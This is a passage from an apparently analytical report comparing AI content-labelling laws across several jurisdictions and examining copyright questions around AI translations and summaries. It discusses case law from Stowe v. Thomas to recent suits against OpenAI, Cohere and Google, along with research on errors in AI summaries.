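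New York has a narrower law for advertising. Since June 2026, advertisers there have had to disclose a "synthetic performer", a digital figure that software has created, reproduced or modified to look like a human performer who is not an identifiable person. The law treats creation and modification alike, but it exempts ads that use AI only to translate a human performer's words. An ad in which AI dubs a real actor into another language therefore needs no notice under New York's law, but the company that supplied the dubbing system must add California's hidden disclosure if people in California can use the system.

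### The four laws compared

| | China | India | South Korea | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering verb | "Generate or edit" | "Created, generated, modified or altered" | "Generated" | "Created or altered" |
| Is text covered? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Exemption for editing | None; a visible label is needed only if the public might be misled | Routine or good-faith editing | None in the Act | Eight listed operations |
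| Translation | Embedded label; visible label arguable | Text not covered; exclusion for recordings | Label | Text not covered; dubbed speech covered |
| Summary | Embedded label; probably a visible one too | Text not covered | Label | Text not covered |
| Who must act | AI services, platforms and people who post | Intermediaries, including those that offer AI tools | Companies that provide AI products or services | Whoever produces the AI system; large platforms from 2027 |

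None of the four countries' laws explicitly distinguishes written translations from written summaries. In the EU, the Commission's Guidelines exempt translations, but not summaries, from marking. A provider that used its EU settings worldwide would therefore leave translations unmarked in China and South Korea, where the marking duty has no exemption for them.

### One article in four places

Suppose a newspaper in each country asks a local chatbot to translate the council article and summarise it, then publishes both texts unchanged on its website.

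In China, the chatbot's provider has to embed a label in the files for both the summary and the translation. The summary probably needs a visible label too, since the chatbot is a writing service and readers could think a journalist wrote the text. The translation falls under the same entry in Article 17, but the provider can argue that the translation conveys what the reporter wrote and confuses nobody. If the newspaper also posts the texts on a social platform, it has to declare that AI made them. The embedded label may be lost before then, because an editor who copies sixty words from a chat window into a web page doesn't copy the file's metadata.

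In South Korea, the chatbot company must label both texts as generated, and its duty is stricter once the texts leave its service. The newspaper has no duty to label them. If an editor deletes the notice along with the chatbot's greeting, readers will see no sign of AI.

In India and California, neither the chatbot company nor the newspaper has to disclose anything about the two texts, because both laws target realistic pictures and recordings. India's rules don't cover written articles at all, so their translation exclusion is irrelevant here. A summary that reverses the council's vote also falls outside both laws, although a false written report can do as much harm as a doctored photograph.

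The result changes when the newspaper publishes the dubbed version (e), because all four laws cover audio. China requires a label that listeners can hear when a voice is imitated. South Korea requires a notice that listeners can recognise if they could mistake the voice for the reporter's. India requires a prominent label unless the translation exclusion applies. California requires only the hidden disclosure, so listeners there may hear no notice.

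### Enforcement

South Korea's Act allows fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government has deferred them for one year from 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect (Park, 2026). Providers that fail to label output therefore face no fine under the Act before January 2027.

California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that left its image generator unmarked for thirty days could owe $150,000. Only the state Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue. SB 1000 also ends any earlier lawsuit about conduct that the new text allows, so a provider that failed to offer the optional visible label in August 2026, when the law still required it, is no longer liable for that failure.

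Enforcement is harder when someone else modifies a provider's system. WITNESS reported that provenance information often disappears after a licensee removes the disclosures, and urged legislators to keep a rule that would end the licence. Under the final version of SB 1000, the provider must either end the licensee's authorisation or send a notice within 72 hours of learning that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and to report back. If it does neither, the provider must tell the Attorney General. Providers do not have to look for such changes, so a licensee that nobody reports could keep producing unmarked pictures.

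In India, an intermediary that ignores the rules risks losing its legal immunity for what users post. That could cost a large platform far more than a fine, so platforms have a reason to label too much. The government has paired the labelling duty with a three-hour deadline for removing illegal content, which leaves moderators little time to work out whether an editor acted in good faith.

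## Is an AI translation a transformed work, and must it be labelled?

An AI translation changes a particular existing text, so it is transformed content, and copyright law treats it as a version that needs the owner's permission. EU transparency law is less strict. The translation system's supplier does not have to mark the text, but a newspaper that publishes it unchecked probably has to label it. Both laws treat a translation as the original carried over into another language, though an American judge once took a very different view.

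### Stowe v. Thomas

Harriet Beecher Stowe paid for a German translation of her anti-slavery novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* to reach Pennsylvania's many German-speaking readers. F. W. Thomas, who ran a German-language newspaper in Philadelphia, commissioned a rival translation without her permission and began to serialise it on 1 January 1853, a few weeks before hers was due. As Bracha (2008) explains in *Commentary on Stowe v. Thomas (1853)*, the two sides agreed on most of the facts but disputed whether the sole right to print a book included the right to translate it. The copyright statute of the time did not mention translation.

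The published report of *Stowe v. Thomas*, a case in the Circuit Court, E.D. Pennsylvania, sets out both sides' arguments. Stowe's lawyers said that words are only signs for ideas, so a perfect translation presents the same creation with different signs. They compared it to a book printed in raised letters for blind readers. If translating a book freed it from copyright, they added, somebody could translate the German version back into English and compete with the original. A good translation would take sales among people who read both languages, and a bad one would damage Stowe's reputation among people who read only German.

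Thomas's lawyers conceded that he had taken every syllable and comma, but argued that copyright protected an author's language and not the thoughts behind it, and that he had replaced all the language. They added that translating a novel takes talent, and that courts already recognised copyright in translations of older books. There was "no hybrid between a thief and a thinker", they argued, so a translation original enough to own could not also be a copy.

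Justice Robert Grier ruled for Thomas. He reasoned that once a book was published, its author kept only the right to print that particular combination of characters. He had seen Robert Burns's poems translated into literal French prose, and thought that calling this a copy of the originals would be "as ridiculous as the translation itself".

Legal writers attacked the decision. In 1870 Congress allowed authors to "reserve" the right to translate their works, and in 1891 it removed the remaining limits. Under modern copyright law, a translator can own the new wording and still need the author's permission, a combination that Thomas's lawyers thought impossible.

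The international translation right also grew in stages. The *1886 Berne Convention* protected authors from one member country against unauthorised translation in the others for ten years after publication. The *1896 additional acts and Interpretative declaration* extended this to the full length of copyright, but authors lost the right for any language in which they had published no translation within ten years. The 1908 revision dropped that condition, though Thailand kept it through a reservation that the UN agency WIPO recorded.

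The 1896 rule would have suited machine translation well. Meta has worked on translating automatically between 200 languages, including Asturian and Luganda, and Techdirt's *Why Meta's Project To Translate Automatically Between 200 Languages Will Be Stymied* predicts that copyright will get in the way. Few novels have an authorised Luganda edition. Under the 1896 rule, anybody could have translated a novel without one into Luganda after ten years, while today the translation right usually lasts for decades after the author's death. But Stowe's lawyers argued that people who read only a bad translation will blame the author for it.

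### Who infringes when software translates a page?

No leading American case concerns a translation button, so the answer has to come from cases about other machines. The answer depends on who causes the translation.

An American reader who clicks "translate" on the council article has to rely on fair use, even if nobody else sees the result. The translation covers the whole article and serves the same purpose as the original, which weighs against fair use, but a reader who cannot read English would not have bought the English version, which weighs in favor.

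The company that makes the browser is in a stronger position. Several American courts require a deliberate act by the defendant for direct infringement. In CoStar v. LoopNet (2004), an appeals court held that an internet service does not directly infringe when its system automatically copies material at a user's request. A company can also be liable for helping others to infringe, but the Supreme Court's Sony decision (1984) protects products with substantial lawful uses, and people can lawfully translate text they wrote themselves. Under Grokster (2005), a company loses that protection if it promotes infringement, so one that advertised its browser as a way to read foreign bestsellers for free would risk losing it.

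A social media platform that translates posts before anyone asks cannot easily argue that its users made the translations. Platforms rely instead on their terms of service, such as Facebook's, which include a licence to translate what users post. That licence covers a user's own holiday story, but a user who pastes in the newspaper's council article cannot license the newspaper's rights.

Website owners may also give permission by not opting out. In Field v. Google (2006), a court found that an author had implicitly allowed Google to store copies of his pages, because he knew about a tag that would have prevented it and did not use it. Google recognises a similar tag that stops it from offering to translate a page, so a court might treat leaving out that tag as consent to translation. This argument is weak for most writers, who have never heard of the tag. It also reverses the usual rule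 that the person who wants to use a work must ask first.

A rival site that publishes an AI translation of the council article can't make these arguments, and it infringes just as Thomas would today. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training of AI models on books was fair use. But according to MultiLingual's *Copyrighted Books Ruled Fair Game for AI Training at Meta and Anthropic*, the ruling suggests that publishing AI translations of those books would still require the copyright holders' approval.

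### What the post-editor owns

The Compendium, the registration manual of the U.S. Copyright Office (2021), excludes from registration any translation that software makes "without human intervention", because the conversion is "merely a mechanical act". It also excludes transliteration, the conversion of one alphabet into another, but a human translation of a Spanish newspaper into Portuguese can be registered. "Mechanical" describes transliteration well but fits language models poorly, since they choose among many acceptable sentences. Slator's *Should AI Translations Qualify for Copyright Protection* points out that the human authorship rule now leads to the same result.

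Many translators now work as post-editors, correcting a machine's draft. Suppose that one of them handles a sentence from the council article:

- Reporter: "Nobody in the public seats clapped, and nobody left."
- AI system: "Nadie en los asientos públicos aplaudió, y nadie se fue."
- Post-editor: "En la tribuna del público nadie aplaudió, pero nadie se marchó."

The post-editor supplied six of the eleven words, moved the setting to the front and changed "and" to "but". One sentence like this may be too little to protect, but a whole book reworked this way should give the post-editor a claim to the changes. Someone who corrected one verb per page would have almost nothing to claim. In either case, the newspaper still controls the reporter's observation about the silent seats, which appears in all three versions. The post-editor would be wise to keep the machine's draft, because it shows what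 to exclude from a US copyright registration.

The question is hard partly because copyright already fits translation awkwardly. Copyright protects expression, as Taivalkoski-Shilov and Koponen (2024) note in *Literary Post-editing and the Question of Copyright*, while a translation keeps the ideas and replaces the expression. CEATL, the European council of literary translators' associations, objects to the term "post-editing" for literary work and finds "reworking" or "adaptation" more accurate. The wording could matter in a negotiation, because "editing" suggests that a finished text already existed, while "adaptation" is the Berne Convention's term for work that earns its own copyright.

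Commercial translators typically transfer their economic rights to the client by contract, according to *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026). American law also lets a client become the legal author of a commissioned translation if both sides agree in writing. *Translation and data ethics* (2026) reports that courts have not tested how original a translation must be before its translator can claim copyright.

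A translator who keeps the rights to a translation can object when someone uses it to make another one. If a publisher feeds the English version of a Norwegian novel into an AI system to produce a Korean edition, the publisher needs permission from both the English translator and the novelist. If the publisher worked from the Norwegian text, it would need only the novelist's permission.

### Why the EU exempts translated text

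The European Commission lists AI translations of text, along with grammar correction, among the edits that need no mark, though its May draft listed translations among those that do. Article 50(2) exempts a system that does not substantially alter the input data "or the semantics thereof". A translation replaces the words of the input, so it fits this exemption only if the test is whether the meaning changes. On that view, translating an article is like converting a file to another format, which is also exempt.

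Stowe's lawyers made nearly the same comparison when they likened a German edition to one in raised letters. They concluded that the author must consent to a translation because it is the same book, while the Commission concludes that readers need no warning because a translation has the same meaning. Both laws are therefore based on the same view of translation, but their rules differ because copyright protects the author's control of the work, while Article 50 protects readers from deception, which an accurate translation does not cause.

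But the exemption is hard to reconcile with the rule that paraphrases need a mark if they change a text's style, structure and meaning. A Spanish version of the council article changes its style at least as much as a light English rewrite does. Someone could also have an AI system translate the article into Spanish and then back into English, producing a reworded English article through two exempt translations. Stowe's lawyers warned that this route could be used to get around copyright, and it might now work for getting around marking. A regulator could reply that the person requested a rewrite in two steps, though the provider's software would process the requests as two ordinary translations.

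### When the translation is wrong

The Commission's list does not require a translation to be accurate. The same entry exempts polishing only if it does not change the text's "substance, meaning, style or messaging", but this condition does not seem to cover translation. A provider could therefore claim the exemption for an inaccurate translation, although the Act's own test, which is based on semantics, suggests that the exemption should not apply.

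Mistranslations can be hard to notice. Suppose the reporter writes, "Councillors tabled a motion to close the pool." In British English, "tabled" means they proposed the motion, but in American English it means they postponed it. An AI translating the sentence into Spanish has to choose between *presentaron* and *aplazaron*. Both read naturally, so a reader who sees only the Spanish cannot tell that the English was ambiguous.

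AI translations can contain errors even when a careful publisher produces them. In 2024 the academic publisher Springer Nature used DeepL, a translation service, to turn an English book about Marx into German. DeepL translated "capital" in the chapter headings as *Hauptstadt* (capital city) instead of *Kapital*. Springer Nature said that the error was rare, that the pilot has ended, and that professional editors review its AI-supported translations.

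A low error rate can still affect many articles. Suppose that a system mistranslates one sentence in 100, that its errors are independent, and that an article has 20 sentences. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A site that publishes 1,000 translated articles a month would publish about 180 with a mistake. Real error rates depend on the languages and the subject.

Marking would not help much with mistranslations. A provider cannot mark only the mistranslations, because a system that could find them would correct them. Marking every translation would not show readers which sentence to doubt. So the exemption from marking is reasonable. Leaving readers without a visible notice is harder to justify, because a notice would prompt them to check the original before relying on a detail.

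### The unreviewed translation

The labelling duty in Article 50(4) does not apply to text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. The European Commission gives a human-reviewed translation of a human-written article as an example of this exception. The exception would be unnecessary here if the duty never covered translations, so the example implies that an unreviewed translation needs a label, even though the provider does not have to mark it.

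Paragraph 136 of the Guidelines, on AI changes made after an editor has approved a text, supports this reading. Suppose an editor approves the council article in English and the website's software then translates it into twelve languages. The paragraph covers text that an AI system has reformulated. That fairly describes the translations, which nobody has reviewed.

The newspaper could argue that "manipulated" should mean the same thing throughout Article 50. In paragraph 59, the Commission says that manipulation under the marking duty goes beyond standard editing, and it lists translation among the exempt edits. But Article 50(4) has no standard-editing exemption of its own. The better reading is that Article 50(4) requires a label, though only the Court of Justice can settle the question. A newspaper can avoid the risk with almost no effort by adding "Machine translation, not reviewed"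 to the page.

A reviewer also has to be able to read the translation. An editor who knows no Polish might use a second system to translate the Polish version back into English and read the result. That would catch some errors, but it mostly shows that the two systems' translations are consistent, and automated review does not count.

The labelling duty applies only to published text, so a translation made by a reader's browser should fall outside it, like a chatbot's answer to a single user. A newspaper's translate button is less clear, because every visitor can press it. If the newspaper stores the translation and shows it to everyone, it has certainly published that text.

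### Why dubbing is different

The translated script of the council article needs no mark, but if a system speaks the same words in the reporter's cloned voice, the provider has to mark the audio. This applies even if the script is accurate, because the voice implies that the reporter said these words, which the script alone does not.

The newspaper probably needs a label too, because the Commission judges separately whether a suspected deep fake is authentic and whether it is truthful. A recording is truthful if its facts are correct, and authentic if it is what it purports to be, including how it came about. A faithful dub is truthful but inauthentic, and failing either test is enough to count as a deep fake. The Commission also says that an AI-adjusted radio broadcast is not a deep fake if the speakers' words and way of speaking stay the same, but dubbing changes both.

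The newspaper's strongest argument is that audiences expect dubbing. The Commission considers context and listeners' expectations, and few people who see a Hollywood actor speak Italian believe that the actor learned it. But traditional dubbing uses another performer's voice, so it doesn't suggest that the actor spoke the lines. Listeners may also know nothing about a local reporter, who could well speak Spanish. The newspaper must also consider children and others in its likely audience who are easier to mislead. For a feature film, the lighter rule for evidently creative works would allow a notice that doesn't interrupt the story.

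The table shows what happens when the newspaper publishes different versions of its own article.

| Version | Must the provider mark it? | Must the newspaper label it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish text, reviewed | No | No |
| Spanish text, unreviewed | No | Probably |
| English text translated into Spanish and back, unreviewed | Arguably not | Probably |
| Spanish audio in a stock voice | Unclear | Only if it could mislead listeners |
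| Spanish audio in the reporter's cloned voice | Yes | Probably, even if reviewed |

The stock voice is unclear because reading a text aloud resembles an exempt format conversion, yet the system generates all of the sound.

### What translators and publishers want

CEATL's *Statement on Artificial Intelligence* demands that publishers clearly state on the final product if they use generative AI at any point in the process. Article 50 requires much less. Its labelling duty for public-interest text does not cover fiction, and it exempts translated text from marking. A publisher can therefore sell a machine-translated novel in the EU with neither a mark nor a label, while a novel that an AI wrote from a prompt carries the provider's mark.

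Readers would struggle to tell whether a book had been translated by AI. The detector that Russell and colleagues used mostly gave machine translations the same label as their English originals, so it would probably still label a human novelist's book as human-written after a machine had translated it. Amazon asks self-publishing authors to tell it about AI translations, but what readers learn will mostly depend on publishers and on the contracts that translators can negotiate.

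Publishers can reply, as Springer Nature did in defending its translations, that review matters more than the tool. This argument is good when applied to a technical manual, where readers mainly want the instructions to be right. It is weaker for a novel, because readers partly pay for the translator's choices. Jörn Cambreleng, who runs the French literary translation organisation Atlas, argues that machine translation is not creative. Even readers who disagree with him could want to know whether a person or a machine made those choices.

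A bare "translated with AI" label doesn't distinguish an unread draft from a text that a translator spent months reworking. Translators could reasonably worry that it hides their work. *Translation and data ethics* treats translators as holders of moral rights in their translations, which would include the right to be named. A label that names the translator and describes their work, such as "Machine translation from English, revised by Ana Ruiz", would serve both translators and readers. If Ruiz only corrected a few verbs, "translated by Ana Ruiz" would give her too much credit and fail to tell readers that a machine did most of the translation.

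## Is an AI summary derived from its source or a new text?

An accurate translation keeps everything the source reports, but a summary leaves most of it out. When an AI cuts the 400-word council article to 60 words, the summary may contain only facts, which nobody owns, or it may also keep the reporter's way of telling the story, which the newspaper owns. Courts in the United States and the EU are still working out how to distinguish the two cases, whereas an English judge in 1740 would have asked how much skill went into the shortening.

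### Fair abridgment

Britain's first copyright statute, in force from 1710, gave authors the sole right to print their books and did not mention shortened versions. In Gyles v. Wilcox (1740), Fletcher Gyles, a London bookseller who held the rights to a long treatise on criminal law by the judge Matthew Hale, sued the publishers of a shorter book, *Modern Crown Law*. It left out repealed statutes and translated Hale's Latin and French passages into English. Lord Hardwicke, the Lord Chancellor, said that a book shortened only "colourably", to get round the statute, infringed. He said a real abridgment was a new book, because it showed the abridger's own invention, learning and judgement. He left the comparison of the two texts to people trained in law.

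The doctrine of fair abridgment began to decline in the United States with Folsom v. Marsh (1841). Charles Upham's life of George Washington was told largely through Washington's own letters, and 353 of its 866 pages came word for word from a twelve-volume edition by Jared Sparks. Justice Joseph Story accepted that a fair abridgment was lawful, but he required real condensation and intellectual labour, and Upham had mostly selected and copied passages. Story considered the quantity and value of the extracts and the harm to sales of the original. These considerations developed into the modern fair use factors and shifted attention from the second writer's effort to the harm to the original author.

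In an 1847 case about an abridgment of one of Story's own legal treatises, Justice John McLean followed the old doctrine that allowed fair abridgments, but said he was yielding to precedent and not to reason or justice. Congress later reversed the rule. Under the Copyright Act of 1909, anyone who abridged a protected work needed the owner's consent to copyright the result, and the 1976 Act lists abridgments and condensations as derivative works.

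AI summaries would fit awkwardly into the old abridgment doctrine even if a court revived it. A language model condenses its source in new sentences, which Upham did not do. But Hardwicke called an abridgment new because of the learning and judgement of the person who made it, and no person exercises either in producing an automatic summary.

### American rulings on AI summaries

Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing a large group of lawsuits against OpenAI in New York, has ruled both ways on summaries. The Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes *Mother Jones*, complained that ChatGPT produced abridgments of its articles. Stein dismissed that part of its claim in April 2025. The summaries gave much of the same information, but he did not find them substantially similar to the articles because they differed in style, tone, length and sentence structure.

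In October 2025 Judge Stein let a similar claim about novels go ahead. ChatGPT had summarised George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* in some detail. Law360 quotes a passage that places the last surviving Targaryens, Viserys and Daenerys, in exile across the Narrow Sea. Stein applied the "more discerning observer" test, which sets aside the unprotected parts of a work before comparing the rest. *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reports that he thought a reasonable jury could find the summary substantially similar to the novel, though it did not include every twist, because it took "such copyrightable elements" as setting, plot and characters. *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (IPWatchdog, 2025) says he added in a footnote that the less refined "ordinary observer" test would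 have led him to the same conclusion.

OpenAI had argued that the authors' complaint did not quote any of ChatGPT's output. MediaPost's *Book Authors Can Proceed With Copyright Claims Against OpenAI* reports that the complaint did describe an outline ChatGPT wrote for a prequel called "A Dawn of Direwolves", using Martin's characters. The outline did not summarize a book Martin had written, but it can still be a derivative work if it borrows enough from his existing books.

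The next ruling came in a suit by fourteen news publishers, including The Atlantic, Forbes and The Guardian, against the Canadian company Cohere (Tobitt, 2025, *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere*). The publishers objected to what they called "substitutive summaries" by Cohere's Command models. According to the law firm Stracher Law, they complained that the summaries mirrored the articles' structure, narrative flow and expressive choices, and were occasionally almost word for word. Some outputs also seemed to get around paywalls. *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) quotes Cohere's reply that Command put "abstracted facts into new and original sentences". Cohere also argued that any copying was minimal.

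Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the claim on 13 November 2025. She thought the publishers' examples did more than recite facts, because some copied wording and others followed an article's organisation and style.

### Why the results differ

The rulings are fairly consistent. Martin invented the Targaryens and their exile, so a summary of his novel can contain a good deal of protected material even when its wording is entirely new. A newly worded summary of a news story usually conveys facts the reporter didn't create, such as a council vote, so a publisher has to show that the summary also follows the way the article was written.

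Two older decisions by the appeals court above Stein and McMahon show that whether a summary infringes depends on how much it takes from its source. In Twin Peaks Productions v. Publications International (1993), the court held that a guidebook infringed a television series by retelling its episodes in detail. In Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline (1999), a company sold English abstracts of articles from a Japanese business newspaper. The court held that most of the abstracts infringed because they tracked the articles almost sentence by sentence, with the facts in the same order, but it cleared two that took much less.

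An AI summary of the council article that reported the vote, the date and the name of the pool would resemble the summaries that Stein allowed. One that followed the reporter's order, from the silent public seats to the vote, would look more like Cohere's, even if it shared few words with the article.

Law professor Matthew Sag was surprised at how easily Stein reached his conclusion about *A Game of Thrones*, a 694-page novel. Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs* quotes Sag and goes further, arguing that a summary should not implicate copyright at all and that nobody should need fair use to defend one. On this view, the ruling threatens book reports and encyclopedia entries as much as chatbots.

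This criticism seems partly right, because Stein said that the summary conveyed the novel's overall feel by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes", and themes are ideas, which copyright does not protect. But the claim that summaries never implicate copyright is hard to reconcile with the Twin Peaks decision or with a statute that lists abridgments as derivative works. Supporters of the ruling can answer that a pupil's book report has a good fair use defence. The critics' best reply is that fair use is expensive to argue in court, and a website that hosts thousands of plot summaries might delete them rather than defend them.

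Stein's October ruling and McMahon's both decided motions to dismiss, where a judge asks only whether the allegations could support a claim. Neither ruling decided whether the summaries were fair use. The combined suits against OpenAI were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026), so no jury had yet compared ChatGPT's summary with Martin's novel.

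McMahon also allowed a trademark claim about false summaries to proceed. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025), the publishers alleged that Command displayed their trademarks alongside articles it had hallucinated. Copyright does not help with an invented passage, but trademark law addresses putting a publisher's name on it, because that may mislead readers about where it came from.

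### Who owns a summary of a court opinion?

In the United States anyone may copy a judge's opinion, so the usual question of whether a summary infringes the copyright in its source does not arise. Disputes over summaries of opinions are about whether the summary is original enough to have its own copyright.

Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, adds "headnotes" to court opinions to summarise their key points of law. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build an AI search engine that would answer legal questions with quotations from opinions, but Thomson Reuters refused it a licence. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not*, ROSS then commissioned about 25,000 "Bulk Memos" from another company. Each contained legal questions with good and bad answers, which the writers had prepared using Westlaw's headnotes.

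In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas thought that a headnote's protection depended on how far it overlapped with the judicial opinion. The ABA Journal reports that he changed his mind in February 2025, deciding that a headnote could be creative by "distilling, synthesizing or explaining part of an opinion". He compared the writer to a sculptor, who makes a work by choosing what to cut from a block of marble that belongs to no artist. By the same reasoning, he thought that even a headnote copied word for word from an opinion could be original.

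He found infringement for 2,243 of the 21,787 headnotes in dispute, or about 10%, and sent the rest to trial. To decide whether a memo's author had copied the headnote or simply read the opinion, he compared all three texts. An invented example shows how this works:

- Opinion: "We do not think that a landlord who knew of the broken stair, and left it, can escape paying for the fall."
- Headnote: "Landlord with notice of defect is liable for injury caused by failure to repair."
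- Memo question: "Is a landlord with notice of a defect liable for injury caused by failure to repair?"

The question looks much more like the headnote than the opinion, which is strong evidence that its author worked from the headnote. The same comparison would help identify the source of an AI summary. A chatbot asked about a novel may have retrieved an encyclopedia's plot summary instead of the book, and its answer could then infringe the encyclopedia's copyright as well as the novelist's.

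ROSS appealed. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* lists the first question before the Third Circuit as whether "a short quote or paraphrase of a judicial holding" is copyrightable, and the second as fair use. Thomson Reuters argued that ROSS could have built its product from the opinions it already had, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. Ritti and Whitford (2026) reported in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* that the judges at the June 2026 hearing concentrated on fair use and on whether ROSS had built a substitute for Westlaw.

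On 29 September 2026 the court ruled that ROSS's use of the headnotes was not fair. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) notes that the judges distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI. Fair use matters only if the material is protected, so the argument that headnotes are too slight for copyright evidently failed. The ruling should encourage companies that pay lawyers to write summaries. It does not help companies that have a language model write them, because the sculptor in Bibas's analogy is a person. Anyone who could identify the machine-written headnotes could copy them.

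### Like Company v Google

Like Company's case about the singer and the dolphins is the first in the EU about when a chatbot's answer reproduces a news article. Rijo reports that the company relies only on the press publishers' right, not copyright. That right covers the "online use" of articles by internet services. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two about training AI models and two about chatbots' answers.

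Advocate General Szpunar would refuse to answer the questions about training. According to CJEU's *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), the Court's press release on his opinion of 3 November, nothing shows that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles, and training is not an online use of a press publication in any case. He concentrated on the answers the models generate.

In section IV.C of the opinion, Szpunar considers that fetching an article to answer a question is an online use, so the publishers' right applies. Whether Google infringed that right depends on what was copied during retrieval and in the answer. The system may make a technical copy of the article as it fetches it. He treats such copies as legally relevant in some circumstances and freely allowed in others, apparently depending on whether the chatbot got around a paywall or a block on scraping. The answer counts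 as a reproduction only if its recognisable reuse of the article's form makes the original unnecessary.

The publishers' right also covers making an article available to the public. Under Szpunar's test for this, the provider infringes, as a rule, when the form of a publisher's articles is systematically recognisable in answers to questions about them. One unusually close answer might be a reproduction without meeting this test.

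The Hungarian court asked who is responsible when the user's own instruction refers to an article, as in "summarise the pool story". Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. According to Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, he seems to think that Google has taken appropriate measures. Nobody yet knows exactly which measures would be enough. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, suggests length limits, instructions against quoting, and software that compares the answer with the original.

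Google also argued that a publisher who leaves articles open to everyone implicitly consents to their use. Szpunar rejected this, partly because the programs that fetch pages for chatbots are much like those that index pages for search, and Google uses the same ones for both. A publisher that blocks them may disappear from search results, so not blocking them does not show consent. He took a similar position on 19 November in a Belgian case. CJEU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) reports his view that when an internet service reuses an article the publisher has already put online, this is a separate act that needs the publisher's agreement.

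Thibault Schrepel does not accept the opinion's economics as settled. He and a second reader went through its 239 points and found 34 that made assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source. His main target is Szpunar's claim that publishers are in a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their articles. If a newspaper that blocks the chatbot also loses its search traffic, Schrepel argues, it can't realistically refuse access, while Google can use another newspaper's articles instead. His criticism is convincing about bargaining power, but it weakens the test for summaries less, because that test would work the same way whatever publishers could charge.

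Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) would exempt more summaries from the publishers' right. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, they argue that the right does not cover a chatbot summary that paraphrases an article within the "very short extracts" the directive exempts. Google funded their research. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, urged the Court to be cautious because the facts sent from Hungary are unclear. For example, if the chatbot invented most of the dolphin summary, that summary offers little guidance on how much of a real article an answer may reuse.

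At the hearing, Google's lawyer said that the model builds text probabilistically instead of retrieving stored passages, as Hong reported for Courthouse News. This is a reasonable answer to an accusation that the model has memorised articles, but a weak one on retrieval, because the system gives the model the whole article before it starts writing.

Szpunar's opinion does not bind the Court. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation, and the Court had not announced a judgment date as of early November. If the judges follow him, the EU test will include whether the summary replaces the original, which American courts leave to fair use. The fact-only summary of the council vote would be safe under either system, even though many residents would read it instead of the article.

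### How summaries change meaning

Neither test depends on whether the summary is accurate, and researchers have found that AI summaries are often inaccurate. Most of the evidence comes from 2025, and newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the error rates below are a poor guide to current systems, though the types of error are more useful.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they came from. They looked for conclusions that were broader than the source supported. A summary might drop the group that a finding applied to, move a result from the past tense to the present, or turn a description into a recommendation. Take an invented study that reports: "The drug reduced pain in most of the 60 adults we treated." Each of these summaries is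 a little shorter and claims a little more:

1. "The drug reduced pain in adults."
2. "The drug reduces pain."
3. "Doctors should offer the drug for pain."

The models that did worst, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the researchers asked them for accuracy. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made overgeneralising more common. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in AI summaries than in human-written summaries of the same articles.

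The comparison with human writers matters because anyone who shortens a text can lose a qualification. Qualifiers like "some" or "in mice" are easy to cut because they take up space and seem to add little. The study suggests that models dropped qualifications more than people did, but the human summaries came from specialists writing for doctors, and a hurried journalist might do worse.

To test AI summaries of news, the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and asked them 100 questions about the news. Its journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers, according to *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (2025). Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors, and 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were either altered or not in the article. Gemini, for example, said that the British health service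 recommends that smokers use methods other than vaping to quit, when the service actually recommends vaping as one way to stop.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC then ran a larger version, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. Journalists assessed around 3,000 answers from the same four assistants and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

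The 20% is the better figure here because the 45% includes answers whose only fault was a missing or misleading source, which doesn't show whether the meaning changed. The assistants were also answering questions, often from several articles at once, which is harder than condensing one article that the user has pasted in. The assessors worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers, but a false statement of what the health service recommends is an error regardless of who assesses it.

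Very short summaries can go wrong just as badly. In December 2024, an Apple feature that condensed phone notifications displayed a false claim, under the BBC's name, that the man accused of killing an American insurance executive had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. Apple suspended the feature for news the following month.

### Why the EU marks summaries that copyright leaves free

The European Commission has not explained why AI summaries need a mark when translations do not, but the evidence on errors suggests a plausible reason. An accurate translator does not decide which facts to include, while summarizing consists largely of such decisions. A summary of the council article could contain no false sentences and still mislead by leaving out the dissenting votes. Three short summaries of the article show how much this concern differs from copyright's.

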